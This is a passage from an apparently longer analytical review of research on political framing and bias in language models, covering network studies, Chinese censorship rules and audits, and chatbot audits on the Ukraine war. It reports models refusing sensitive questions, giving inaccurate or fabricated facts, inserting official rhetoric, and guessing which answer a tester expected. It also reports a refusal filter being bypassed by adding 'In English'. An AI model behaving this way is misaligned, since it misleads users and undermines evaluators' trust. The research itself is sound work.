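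*Cognitive networks identify AI biases on societal issues in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Franchino and colleagues, 2026) builds networks of this kind from 33,000 texts by seven models on climate change, global warming and health misinformation. Six models wrote in English and five in Italian, each producing 1,000 texts per topic and language. The prompt asked what the model thought about the topic and told it to answer according to its "inner beliefs" and write as long a reply as possible. Each set of 1,000 texts came from a single wording of the prompt.

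The researchers used software to parse every sentence, then combined the grammatical links between words in all of a model's texts on a topic into one network. A word's degree is the number of different words it was linked to. The researchers compared degree, closeness and frequency across four of the models in English. The table shows how often some words appeared per text on climate change. A dash means the word was not among the model's 20 most frequent, excluding "climate" and "change".

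| Word | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| scientific | – | 6.0 | – | – |
| debate | – | 2.8 | – | – |
| sustainable | 2.4 | – | – | 2.4 |
| action | 2.3 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| human | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| we | 2.3 | – | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| I | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Haiku was the most distinctive model. It linked "scientific" to about 480 different words and "debate" to about 310, and its other frequent words included "consensus" and "evidence". De Duro and colleagues describe this as an academic style and contrast it with GPT-3.5's more human-centred style, marked by words such as "sustainable", "human" and "action". The texts on health misinformation showed a similar contrast. The researchers acknowledge that their cut-off of the 20 most frequent words was arbitrary, but the pattern was the same when they used 60.

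Changing the topic's name from "climate change" to "global warming" hardly affected the networks. In Haiku's network, "scientific" had a closeness of 0.58 under both names. This comparison covers one pair of terms that differ little politically, so it doesn't conflict with the much larger effects of loaded terms in *Framing the Narrative*.

### How similar the models were

The researchers combined each word's degree, closeness and frequency into a profile and compared profiles between models using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two profiles have the same proportions. Each of the four models had a list of 20 words on climate change. For 73 of these 80 entries, the average similarity with the other models was at least 0.9. The lowest scores were for Haiku's "multifaceted" (0.37) and "debate" (0.41).

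Similar profiles are limited evidence of similar framing. Cosine similarity ignores size, so a word can be several times as prominent in one model as in another and still have a similar profile. "Scientific" scored 0.94 in Haiku even though Haiku used it far more than the other models did. The profile also leaves out which words the links lead to. "Community" could have 400 links in each of two models, mostly to words about victims in one and mostly to words about local government in the other, and the profiles would match.

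The part of the study closest to framing analysis looks at each word's neighbours in the network. In 100 of Llama 3's texts on climate change, the most frequent neighbour of "emission" was "reduce", while "community" was linked to "vulnerable", "marginalized", "coastal" and "protect". The texts thus present emissions as something to cut and communities as people to protect. Two of the researchers read the same texts and coded them for these two themes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for emissions and 0.74 for communities. Their coding confirms that the themes were present, but they had chosen the themes from the frequent words, so it does not show whether the network missed others. They also did this only for Llama 3, so there is no comparison with other models.

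All seven models are now old, and none is Chinese. The four in the table differ in size as well as developer, which De Duro and colleagues mention as a possible explanation for their different results. The study shows that networks can distinguish between models, but it was not designed to compare countries.

### Reading a stance into the words

De Duro and colleagues interpret Haiku's frequent use of "I", and the absence of "we" from its list, as a sign that it frames climate change in terms of individual responsibility. The table doesn't support this. Mistral and Llama used "I" more often than Haiku did. The prompt also asked what the model thought, which invites sentences beginning "I think" or "I believe", whether or not they concern responsibility. The difference in "human" is also the opposite of what this interpretation would predict, since Haiku used the word about twice as often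 as GPT-3.5, possibly in phrases such as "human activity".

They also found that "action" is central in every model, which they read as a bias towards calls to action. Its closeness on climate change was between 0.55 and 0.59, but "it" and "impact" also scored 0.59 in GPT-3.5's network. In networks this dense, nearly every frequent word is about two steps from everything else, so a word's closeness means little without the range for other words of similar frequency.

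Pictures of networks make such readings more tempting. Most drawing programs start from random positions and pull linked words together, so the same network can look different each time, and two unlinked words can end up side by side. Colour can also mislead. De Duro and colleagues used a dictionary to colour words as positive, negative or neutral. In their picture, the neighbours of "community" look mostly positive because they include "protect" and "justice", but the dictionary treats "justice" as positive even when a text describes justice being denied.

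The researchers tested one claim about positive words without relying on a picture of the network. They kept each network's links but shuffled the positive, negative and neutral labels among the words, and counted how often two positive words were linked. In the texts on health misinformation, the real networks had more such links than the shuffled ones, especially for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the models put positive words together, though it still depends on the dictionary used to label the words.

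Researchers can check whether a link reflects a stance by collecting the sentences that produced it, removing the model's name and having people code what each sentence claims. For the link between "Taiwan" and "province" in model B, people would need to read only 16 sentences.

### Answer length

Longer answers produce more links whatever their content. The word "address", as in addressing climate change, appears to show this effect in the study by De Duro and colleagues.

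| Model | Uses per text | Linked words | Closeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 410 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.8 | 430 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.7 | 410 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0 | 620 | 0.53 |

Llama used the word only slightly more often than the other models did but linked it to about 50% more words. Its degrees were higher for most of the words it shared with the other models, while its closeness scores tended to be lower. Longer texts would explain both, because they add links as well as rare words that are far from everything else. A more varied vocabulary would have a similar effect. The researchers had noticed large differences in length, so they asked for the longest possible reply, but models differ in how much they write in response to that request. The frequencies are also per text, not per word.

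If a network links words that appear in the same sentence, a model that writes longer sentences will have a denser network. A sentence with 10 content words contains 45 pairs, and one with 20 contains 190. Sentence length also complicates comparisons between languages, since Chinese writers often use commas to join clauses that would be separate sentences in English. Drawing the same number of words from each model and counting pairs within a fixed span, such as ten words, removes most of the effect.

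### Negation and who acts on whom

"Taiwan is a province of China" and "Taiwan is not a province of China" produce the same link once the software deletes "not". The Jaccard index would still be 0.36 if all 16 of model B's shared sentences were denials. Attribution causes the same problem, because "Beijing calls Taiwan a province" reports a claim without endorsing it. Replacing "not a province" with a single unit such as "not_province" catches simple denials but misses sentences such as "few Taiwanese would accept that the island is a province".

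The links in an ordinary co-occurrence network also have no direction, so the network can't distinguish "Beijing provokes Taipei" from "Taipei provokes Beijing". A signed, directed network can, because its nodes are actors and each link runs from the actor who does something to the actor affected. The link's sign shows whether the relation is supportive, hostile or neutral.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) used such networks in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* to compare Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia launched in October 2025 in which xAI's Grok either copies or rewrites Wikipedia's articles. They selected heavily viewed pages that exist in both: 185 on American politics, 150 on geopolitics and 60 on conspiracy theories. Software converted each sentence into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who does what to whom, regardless of phrasing. For example, if Senator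 Mark Kelly credits Donald Trump with a peace deal, the network gains a supportive link from Kelly to Trump. Whether a link was positive or negative depended on a list of relation types that earlier researchers had compiled by hand.

For each actor with enough signed links, Hadad and colleagues calculated:

balance = (supportive − hostile) / (supportive + hostile)

They calculated this balance separately for outgoing links, which describe how the actor treats others, and incoming links, which describe how others treat the actor. If a model's texts gave Beijing three supportive and nine hostile outgoing links, Beijing's outgoing balance would be −0.5.

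Most links in both encyclopedias were neutral, and more than 75 percent of the actors had nearly the same balances in both. The exceptions included Marco Rubio and the commentator Candace Owens. Most of the exceptions differed in either their outgoing or their incoming balance, but not both.

Some of this similarity may come from the study's design. Hadad and colleagues found that Grokipedia is more likely to copy popular pages unchanged, and the networks are based on popular pages. They also kept only actors who appear in both encyclopedias, so the comparison can't show when one encyclopedia leaves an actor out, although omission is part of framing. Finally, they merged different names for the same actor, which is necessary for counting. In texts about Taiwan, however, this would merge "Taiwan's government" with "the Taiwan authorities" and erase a difference in framing.

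In a separate test of tone, a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, classified each sentence in the articles' introductions by whether it praised someone and whether it focused on a dispute. The two encyclopedias' praise scores were moderately correlated, at 0.47 on American politics and 0.65 on geopolitics. But Grokipedia praised Trump, Rubio and Pete Hegseth more than Wikipedia did and put less emphasis on controversy about them. A network of actors may not show these differences, because calling a politician "visionary" adds no link between two actors.

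### Models from different countries

No published study seems to use networks of words or actors to compare the answers of models from different countries. The closest work lacks either such networks or models from different countries. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* compares networks built from policy documents of the United States, the European Union and China. Hadad and colleagues compare an encyclopedia written by an American model with one written by people.

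Nadeem and colleagues compared American and Chinese models by the actors they mention. In the Urdu headlines from their study of Pakistani politics, they counted how often Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and DeepSeek named particular people, countries and organisations, and measured the sentiment attached to each. These counts give the nodes of a co-occurrence network but not its links. They can show that a model mentions the army often, but not whether it mentions the army alongside security or alongside coups. *Techno-Polarization on the East-West Axis in AI-Based Algorithmic Communication* compares ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 on individual freedoms, state authority and media regulation, but it uses qualitative content analysis, in which researchers read and interpret the answers.

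Researchers can also ask models for associations directly. *Cognitive network science reveals bias in GPT-3, ChatGPT, and GPT-4* (2023) built networks from the words that models gave in response to other words, and found that the three models differed greatly in how many negative and stereotyped associations they gave. *Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts* (2026) explains that such networks combine free associations with ratings of whether each word is positive or negative, while textual networks take their links from written text. Free associations would avoid the problems of answer length and negation, and a researcher could easily collect them for "Taiwan" from American and Chinese models. But few people ask a chatbot for word associations, and the results might not match the model's ordinary answers.

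Comparing networks across languages also requires deciding what counts as a word. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so software has to divide each sentence into words. If it treats 台湾省 ("Taiwan Province") as one word, the network has no link between "Taiwan" and "province", even if the phrase is in every answer. The link is very strong if the software splits the phrase into 台湾 and 省. Chinese and English words also don't match one to one. 民主 means both "democracy" and "democratic", which most English software counts as separate words, so "democracy" will tend to look more frequent in Chinese.

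Researchers can reduce these problems by giving the software a fixed list of political terms and checking the result with a second segmentation program. Translating every answer into English first avoids segmentation but introduces the translator's choices. The cleanest comparison is between American and Chinese models that answer the same prompts in Chinese, because any segmentation error then affects both groups. Such errors will still distort the result if one group uses phrases such as 台湾省 more often.

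## Chinese models on politically sensitive questions

Companies that offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China have to control what it writes about politics. The chatbot can refuse to answer, repeat the official position or leave out whatever contradicts that position. A study that counts only refusals and a study that scores only answers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

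### What the rules require

The basic rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. They require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model (by retraining it, for example) and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

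The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an API. They don't cover a copy of a Chinese model that, for example, a German university runs on its own computers, although that copy keeps whatever its developer trained into it.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out how to test a service. It took effect in November 2025.

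| Test | Minimum number of questions | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated content | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5% refused |

The standard requires the questions a model should answer to include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by blocking everything about China. Its model has to answer many questions about the country without producing banned content, which gives the company a reason to train it on official positions as well as on refusals. The standard also calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

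*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, says companies must pass these tests before a public launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered. CEIAS thinks companies probably write their own questions to check for excessive refusal, so a model could pass and still refuse many harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

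### Why refusals need a score

The way a study scores refusals can reverse the ranking of two models. The models below are invented, and each received 100 questions about China. Answers favourable to Beijing score +1, mixed answers 0 and critical answers −1.

| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable answers | 10 | 40 |
| Mixed answers | 10 | 30 |
| Critical answers | 30 | 30 |
| Refusals | 50 | 0 |
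| Score without refusals | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Score with refusals as 0 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Score with refusals as +1 | +0.30 | +0.10 |

Model X looks more critical of Beijing than the other model if researchers drop its refusals, but more supportive if they count each refusal as support. Neither method is right in general, because refusing to discuss the Tiananmen killings serves the government, while refusing to praise Xi Jinping doesn't. Researchers should publish the refusal rate and show whether the ranking of models stays the same under different scoring methods, as Guey and colleagues did for neutral answers.

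Refusing to answer can make a model look less favourable to Beijing. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had judges compare a model's Chinese and English answers to the same question and pick the one more favourable to the government or leader concerned. The judges usually picked a full answer over a refusal, so a model that refused only in Chinese looked less favourable in Chinese.

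*Model Audit* updates that comparison with nine newer models and 828 questions. It drops every question that a model refused in either language. This removes the distortion but also a lot of data, because DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 percent of the questions and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent.

Models from outside China also refuse political questions, as Gemini's rate shows. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) ran tests from Australia on ten models, most of them American. Fortune (2026) reported that the models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent about freer countries. A study of refusals by Chinese models therefore needs models from other countries for comparison.

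### Refusals, length and accuracy in nine models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu compared how four Chinese and five American models answered politically sensitive questions. They wrote 145 requests beginning "Please tell me about…", with subjects from three sources: events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They sent each request to almost every model 100 times through an API, each time in a separate conversation. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

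They classed 30 of the subjects as less sensitive, including Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's *1984*, because China permits some public discussion of them. The table gives results for Chinese prompts at the lowest temperature used for each model. The two length columns leave out refusals.

| Model | Refused | Characters per answer, all subjects | Characters per answer, less sensitive subjects | Completely inaccurate |
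| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaiChuan | 60.2% | 337 | 422 | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek | 36.5% | 425 | 602 | 22.6% |
| Ernie Bot | 31.7% | 246 | 321 | 17.7% |
| ChatGLM | 9.9% | 447 | 457 | 8.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 513 | 550 | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2.4% | 382 | 413 | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 965 | 1,102 | 8.0% |
| Llama 2 | 1.3% | 318 | 322 | – |
| Llama 2 uncensored | 2.8% | 328 | 331 | – |

Every Chinese model refused more often than every American one, and the gap is large. The Chinese models refused much less on the 30 less sensitive subjects, so they were probably not just worse at answering. BaiChuan refused most on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues, but refused few questions about Chinese leaders and policies.

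The difference in answer length is less clear. Pan and Xu report that the Chinese models wrote less on average even when refusals are excluded. But most of that gap comes from GPT-4o, and both DeepSeek and ChatGLM wrote more than GPT-4 and the Llama models. Comparing each model with itself is more informative. Across all subjects, answers from DeepSeek, Ernie and BaiChuan were 20 to 29 percent shorter than their answers on the less sensitive subjects, while no other model's were more than 12 percent shorter. This suggests that three of the four Chinese models gave more limited answers on sensitive subjects even when they did not refuse.

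An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, for example, that Gao Yu is a journalist the authorities arrested. Pan and Xu describe three patterns. One Chinese model disputed that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Another described internet regulation without mentioning the Great Firewall. A third wrote that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

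The percentages seem to be shares of all responses, including refusals, which makes models that often refuse look more accurate. If only answered questions were counted, the inaccuracy rate would be about 21 percent for BaiChuan, 26 percent for Ernie and 36 percent for DeepSeek, compared with 10 percent for GPT-4. The automatic check matched human judgements only 83 percent of the time, so small differences between models are not reliable.

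Counting made-up information as a sign of censorship is also debatable, and Noels and colleagues chose not to. Pan and Xu accept that some of it may be ordinary mistakes by a model trained on little text about the subject, but they count it because it also keeps correct information from the user.

All the models that could take prompts in both languages refused at least as often in Chinese as in English, though the language gap was smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. But the prompts weren't exact translations. In the full list that Pan and Xu published, the Chinese version of "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" is "June Fourth incident" (六四事件), and the Chinese version of "The Great Chinese Famine" is "the three years of difficulty" (三年困难时期). The harsher English terms may have caused extra refusals in English and made the effect of language look smaller than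 it is.

### Questions about other countries

CEIAS tested whether the rules also affect answers unrelated to China. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from national cuisine to the treatment of political opposition. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to models hosted by many companies.

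Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3. A score of 2 meant material about China replaced much of the answer, and a 3 meant the answer barely discussed the country in question and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. For example, when CEIAS asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to the Communist Party's commitment to peaceful development.

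About a third of Kimi's answers on sensitive subjects scored 2 or 3, as did about a quarter of DeepSeek V3.2's. The table shows each model's share of such answers on the ten subjects with the most switches, on the question about each country's policy towards Taiwan, and on all 40 questions about Taiwan itself.

| Model | Ten subjects, English | Ten subjects, Mandarin | Policy towards Taiwan, English | Questions about Taiwan |
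| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 75% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 14% | 14% | 86% | 97.5% |

The average for the ten subjects rose from 24 percent in English to 59 percent in Mandarin. Qwen was the exception, and most of its switches in English seem to come from the Taiwan question. If Taiwan is one of the ten subjects, Qwen switched in only about 6 percent of its answers on the other nine.

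CEIAS concludes that the subject of a question, rather than the country it concerns, triggers the switch. The results were the same for China's friends and rivals, and questions about food, geography or education caused almost no switches. Taiwan is an exception. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that the island is an inalienable part of China.

The experiment worded each subject only one way, so it can't show whether the models reacted to the subject or to a particular keyword. Asking about "parties that want to replace the government" instead of "opposition" would help separate these. OpenRouter can also send the same model's traffic to different hosts, some with their own system prompts. The Mandarin run took place almost four weeks after the English one, so a change of host could explain part of the difference between languages, but probably not all of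 it, since the rate rose sharply for three models from three companies.

### Chinese models that criticise China

Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, tested much newer models for Vals AI, a model evaluation company. He asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of free-response questions about China in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese. Some questions were factual, and others were about opinions or what ought to happen.

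The Chinese models varied widely. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and wrote that the United Nations, journalists and several governments had documented the violations extensively. Ozerov's main chart appears to rank 25 models from most to least pro-China. Chinese models take the first six places, led by the old DeepSeek R1, but Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro is 14th, below three American models and one from South Korea. OpenAI's models and Grok are at the least pro-China end.

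Most of the recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer and were more likely to endorse official positions, but DeepSeek's latest model still refused often. Asking in simplified Chinese made the answers of most models, including American ones, more favourable to China, but the effect was much larger in Chinese models. Questions in traditional Chinese, which people use mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong, got slightly less favourable answers than questions in simplified Chinese.

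Ozerov suspected that a model infers who is asking from the language of the prompt. To test this, he added a system prompt saying that a company in a particular country was using the model internally. Some models wrote more favourably about China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. This supports his explanation, though a model could respond to the stated country without also using language as a clue.

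Ozerov also ran Chinese models inside an agent harness, software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. In two coding harnesses, the models typically gave fewer refusals and endorsed official positions less often. He doesn't establish why. One possibility is that a harness's long technical instructions make the exchange look less like a member of the public asking about politics. Forcing yes/no answers also changed the results, sometimes substantially, and models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected.

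Political framing also appeared in tasks that weren't about politics. Some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China. A test with only political questions would miss this.

### The standpoint in "pro-China lean"

Ozerov counts an answer as leaning pro-China if it meets any of three conditions: it matches the official line, it describes China's government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or it sides with government authority on what ought to happen.

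The first condition applies whether or not the official position is true. China's government says it has greatly reduced poverty, and a model's answer that matches this claim repeats both an official narrative and a well-established fact. The score therefore measures agreement with Beijing rather than error or propaganda.

The second condition determines whose values are used to decide what counts as praise. If a model writes that the Party puts social stability ahead of free expression, a liberal reader in Paris would probably take this as criticism, while a Party official could take it as a compliment. Ozerov's definition counts it as criticism. Stating that choice openly is better than leaving it to the judge, but a researcher who chose the official's interpretation would get different scores from the same texts.

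The third condition covers attitudes that may have nothing to do with China. A model whose answers favour strong police powers in every country would lean pro-China on questions about policing, even if its other answers were critical of Beijing. Reporting the three conditions separately would distinguish support for China's government from a general preference for authority.

Zero on this scale also isn't a neutral point, because an accurate answer about mass detention in Xinjiang will normally be critical and score below zero.

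### Five chatbots read closely

*Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (Zhang, 2025) compared DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's Ernie with ChatGPT and Claude. Zhang classified the tone of each answer, its framing (patriotic, critical, factual or evasive) and whether the chatbot answered, refused or changed the subject. The test was much smaller than the others, but it shows what the answers contained.

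All three Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie, refused or deflected a general question about the Tiananmen protests. When asked about differing views of the protests, DeepSeek praised the Party's development goals instead. On other subjects, the three often behaved differently, so a ranking of them by loyalty would depend on the question. Asked whether Taiwan has a president, DeepSeek declined to answer, while Doubao corrected the title to "local administrative head". Asked why China doesn't recognise Taiwan's independence, DeepSeek argued the official case and Doubao refused. Asked about China's military expansion in Asia, DeepSeek described the Chinese, American and regional views, Doubao refused, and Ernie denied that China was undermining American influence.

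Two questions about the 2019 Hong Kong protests had opposite premises, so they work as a rough pair of reversed statements.

| Premise of the question | Chinese chatbots | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The protests damaged stability and the economy | Condemned the protests | Described the damage and left out the protesters' motives |
| The protests advanced democracy and freedom | Condemned the protests | Described a democratic awakening |

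ChatGPT accepted the premises of both questions, while the Chinese chatbots rejected the premise that conflicted with the official position. ChatGPT also mostly accepted the premise of a question about how China had "eliminated" terrorism in Xinjiang. Using only that question would have made ChatGPT look much more similar to the Chinese chatbots than it was. ChatGPT could also be one-sided against China. Its answer about facial recognition described state repression but left out the government's stated reasons, such as fighting crime, while Claude's answer included both.

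A weakness of Zhang's "factual" category is that it can include framing. The paper's example of a factual answer credits the Communist Party with leading economic transformation and then lists official growth and income figures. Even if the numbers are all right, choosing them and crediting the Party for them is framing in Entman's sense.

### Where the results conflict

Pan and Xu found that most Chinese models refused about a third of questions or more, though ChatGLM refused only 10 percent. Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse. Model version probably explains much of the difference. All four Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested date from before the standard limiting unnecessary refusals took effect, three from 2023 and one from early 2025. The questions also differ, since Pan and Xu chose subjects that the government had censored. DeepSeek is an exception to the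 trend toward fewer refusals.

In a benchmark by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 percent of cases, according to Jarvis AI's Czech report *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The benchmark covered 967 topics that the models tend to avoid, so those percentages don't show how Chinese models answer political questions in general.

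Studies disagree on how much the prompt language matters. CEIAS found that using Mandarin more than doubled the rate of official rhetoric. But *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which used more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, found almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese for DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen. A ceiling effect could explain part of this difference. If a chatbot already refuses or repeats the official line in English, switching to Mandarin can't add much, whereas questions about Kenya or Estonia leave more room for an increase. In *Model Audit*, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro shows only a small gap between languages on China because its English answers are already strongly favourable.

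Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* reports that when Qwen was asked whether negative foreign opinion threatens China's security, its English answer followed the Chinese leadership's priorities more closely than its Chinese and Danish answers did. This is only one question, but the result is consistent with CEIAS's finding that language made little overall difference to Qwen's answers.

GLM's answers probably depend on the subject, the language and the route of access. In Ozerov's test, Z.ai's GLM criticised China's human rights record in English. When Lingua Sinica asked Z.ai's model about Taiwan, it recited the official line. Asked about the 2008 earthquake, it stopped mid-reasoning when the activist Ai Weiwei came up. The abrupt stop suggests a separate filter, which an API user might never encounter. But a filter can't explain everything, because GLM-5 also switched to official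 rhetoric on half of CEIAS's questions about Taiwan when accessed through OpenRouter. CEIAS's results also suggest that GLM's critical answer in English may not predict its answers in Chinese.

Pan and Xu's manual tests of the apps found restrictions that don't appear in their API data. Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history. Censorship can persist when a model runs locally, without the app. CEIAS cites a study that found it in local copies of DeepSeek R1, but China Media Project found that a local copy of a different model, DeepSeek V3, would discuss Tiananmen.

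Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone tested the same answers. If a chatbot answered a question about China's economy with Zhang's example of the Party and its growth figures, Zhang would classify the answer as factual. Pan and Xu would record it as an answer rather than a refusal, and count it as accurate if it contained the key facts. CEIAS would give it 0, because a question about China's economy makes China relevant. Ozerov would probably classify it as pro-China.

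## Audits of public chatbots on wars and civil rights

Auditors question the public version of a chatbot, with the system prompt, filters and web search that API tests usually leave out. Audits are therefore the most direct evidence of what people read when they ask a chatbot about a war or an election.

Auditors of public chatbots have little control over test conditions. They can't read the system prompt, set the temperature or stop the company from changing the model halfway through. Many type in each question by hand and only once, so they can't tell a stable difference between two chatbots from chance. An audit can also change the product. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR sent Microsoft the searches on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, and Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Repeating the test would now turn up fewer failures, even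 if the summaries had not improved on other questions.

### Five chatbots from five countries

*How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) is a small audit by Russia Matters, a Harvard-based website about US–Russian relations. On 21 July 2026 the website's staff opened free accounts with five chatbots and asked each the same nine questions within two hours. The table shows the answers to five of the questions.

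| | Claude (US) | Mistral (France) | DeepSeek (China) | Alice (Russia) | Lapathoniia (Ukraine) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When did the war start? | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 | 2014 |
| Who started it? | Russia | Russia | Russia | Declined, then "Russia" | Russia |
| Who is responsible for its continuing? | Mainly Russia | Russia, Ukraine and Western states | Russia and Ukraine | Declined | Russia |
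| Who is winning? | Neither side | Neither side | Neither side | Neither side | Russia has an advantage |
| Who benefits? | China, India, arms makers | Russia, China, arms makers | US, Turkey, North Korea | US, EU, China, Ukraine | US, EU |

These entries come from the full answers that Russia Matters published. Its summary misreports some of them, saying that DeepSeek dated the war to 2024 and that Mistral blamed only Russia for the war's continuation. Mistral's answer actually gave Ukraine part of the responsibility "for resisting", which is closer to DeepSeek's answer than to Claude's on that question.

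Russia Matters criticises DeepSeek for leaving China off the list of beneficiaries, although China sells drone parts to both sides. But none of the five chatbots named its own country. Claude's answer left out American arms sales, which both DeepSeek and Alice mentioned. Each chatbot gave only one answer, so the pattern could be a coincidence, but it would be easy to test by repeating the questions.

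Two of the chatbots show that an audit can pick up effects of the product around the model. Alice, made by the Russian search company Yandex, gave the same stock reply to three questions about responsibility, saying that it could be mistaken on some topics and so had better stay silent. The first reply was in Russian, and when the staff added "In English", Alice answered "Russia". The identical replies suggest a filter, which the follow-up seems to have bypassed. Russian state censorship heavily influences Yandex's search engine, according to Euronews (2026), and people in Russia have few other chatbots to choose from.

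Lapathoniia's answers seem to depend on whatever its web search returned. When asked who benefits from the war, it cited an article on the question-and-answer site Quora and added that other material it had found was irrelevant. Russia Matters calls it remarkable that a Ukrainian chatbot admitted Russia had the advantage. But three questions later Lapathoniia described the front as a stalemate, so the earlier answer may reflect one retrieved page more than a consistent position.

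All five chatbots called the conflict a war rather than a "special military operation". Their agreement is weak evidence, because the first question had already called it "the Russia-Ukraine war" and later ones referred to "this war". The prompt language also matters. A contributor to the Kyiv Independent found that DeepSeek consistently identified Russia as the aggressor in English and Ukrainian, but that 29 percent of its Russian-language responses shifted towards the Kremlin's account. Some of these described the invasion as an operation to protect the people of Donbas.

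### Putin and Zelenskyy in four American chatbots

Roman and colleagues looked more closely at framing in *“The architect of the invasion” vs. “a symbol of resilience”* (*Media, War & Conflict*, 2026). In November 2024, they did a qualitative content analysis of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude about the war and the two countries' presidents.

The chatbots' emphasis, tone and moral judgements generally resembled those of most American and European news organisations, with Russia as the aggressor and Ukraine as the victim. In Entman's terms, the answers shared a diagnosis of the cause and a moral judgement. The resemblance was even stronger when the prompt specified a Russian or Ukrainian identity. The chatbots didn't move towards Moscow's position when given a Russian identity, which is surprising because models usually move towards the user's politics, as in the tests with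 political biographies in *Framing the Narrative*.

Roman and colleagues also found that the chatbots struggled to put Russian government propaganda in context, and they conclude that chatbots are unreliable narrators, prone to bias. The evidence for unreliability is stronger than the evidence for bias. Russia invaded Ukraine, so an answer that calls it the aggressor can match Western newspapers because both are accurate. Because all four chatbots are American, the study can't show whether only American chatbots frame the war this way. In the Russia Matters test, the French, Chinese and Ukrainian chatbots also blamed Russia for starting the war.

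### Counting Russian sources

Much of the argument about chatbots and the war concerns how often chatbots spread the Kremlin's claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated arguments from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, a third of the time. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network published more than 3.6 million articles in a year, apparently aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.

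*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. The researchers counted the sources in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They wrote one neutral, one leading and one malicious question on each of five topics: NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes. They put all 15 questions to each chatbot in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which gave 300 responses. They used new accounts and connected through countries where those languages are spoken.

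A response counted if it cited at least one source linked to the Russian state. Such sources included official channels, state media such as RT and Sputnik, and sites tied to the intelligence services or to covert information operations.

| Question type | Example on peace talks | Responses with a Russian state-linked source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | What are the main obstacles to peace in the Ukraine-Russia war? | 11% |
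| Leading | Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war? | 18% |
| Malicious | A self-described journalist asks how Ukraine and NATO are dragging out the war for profit | 24% |

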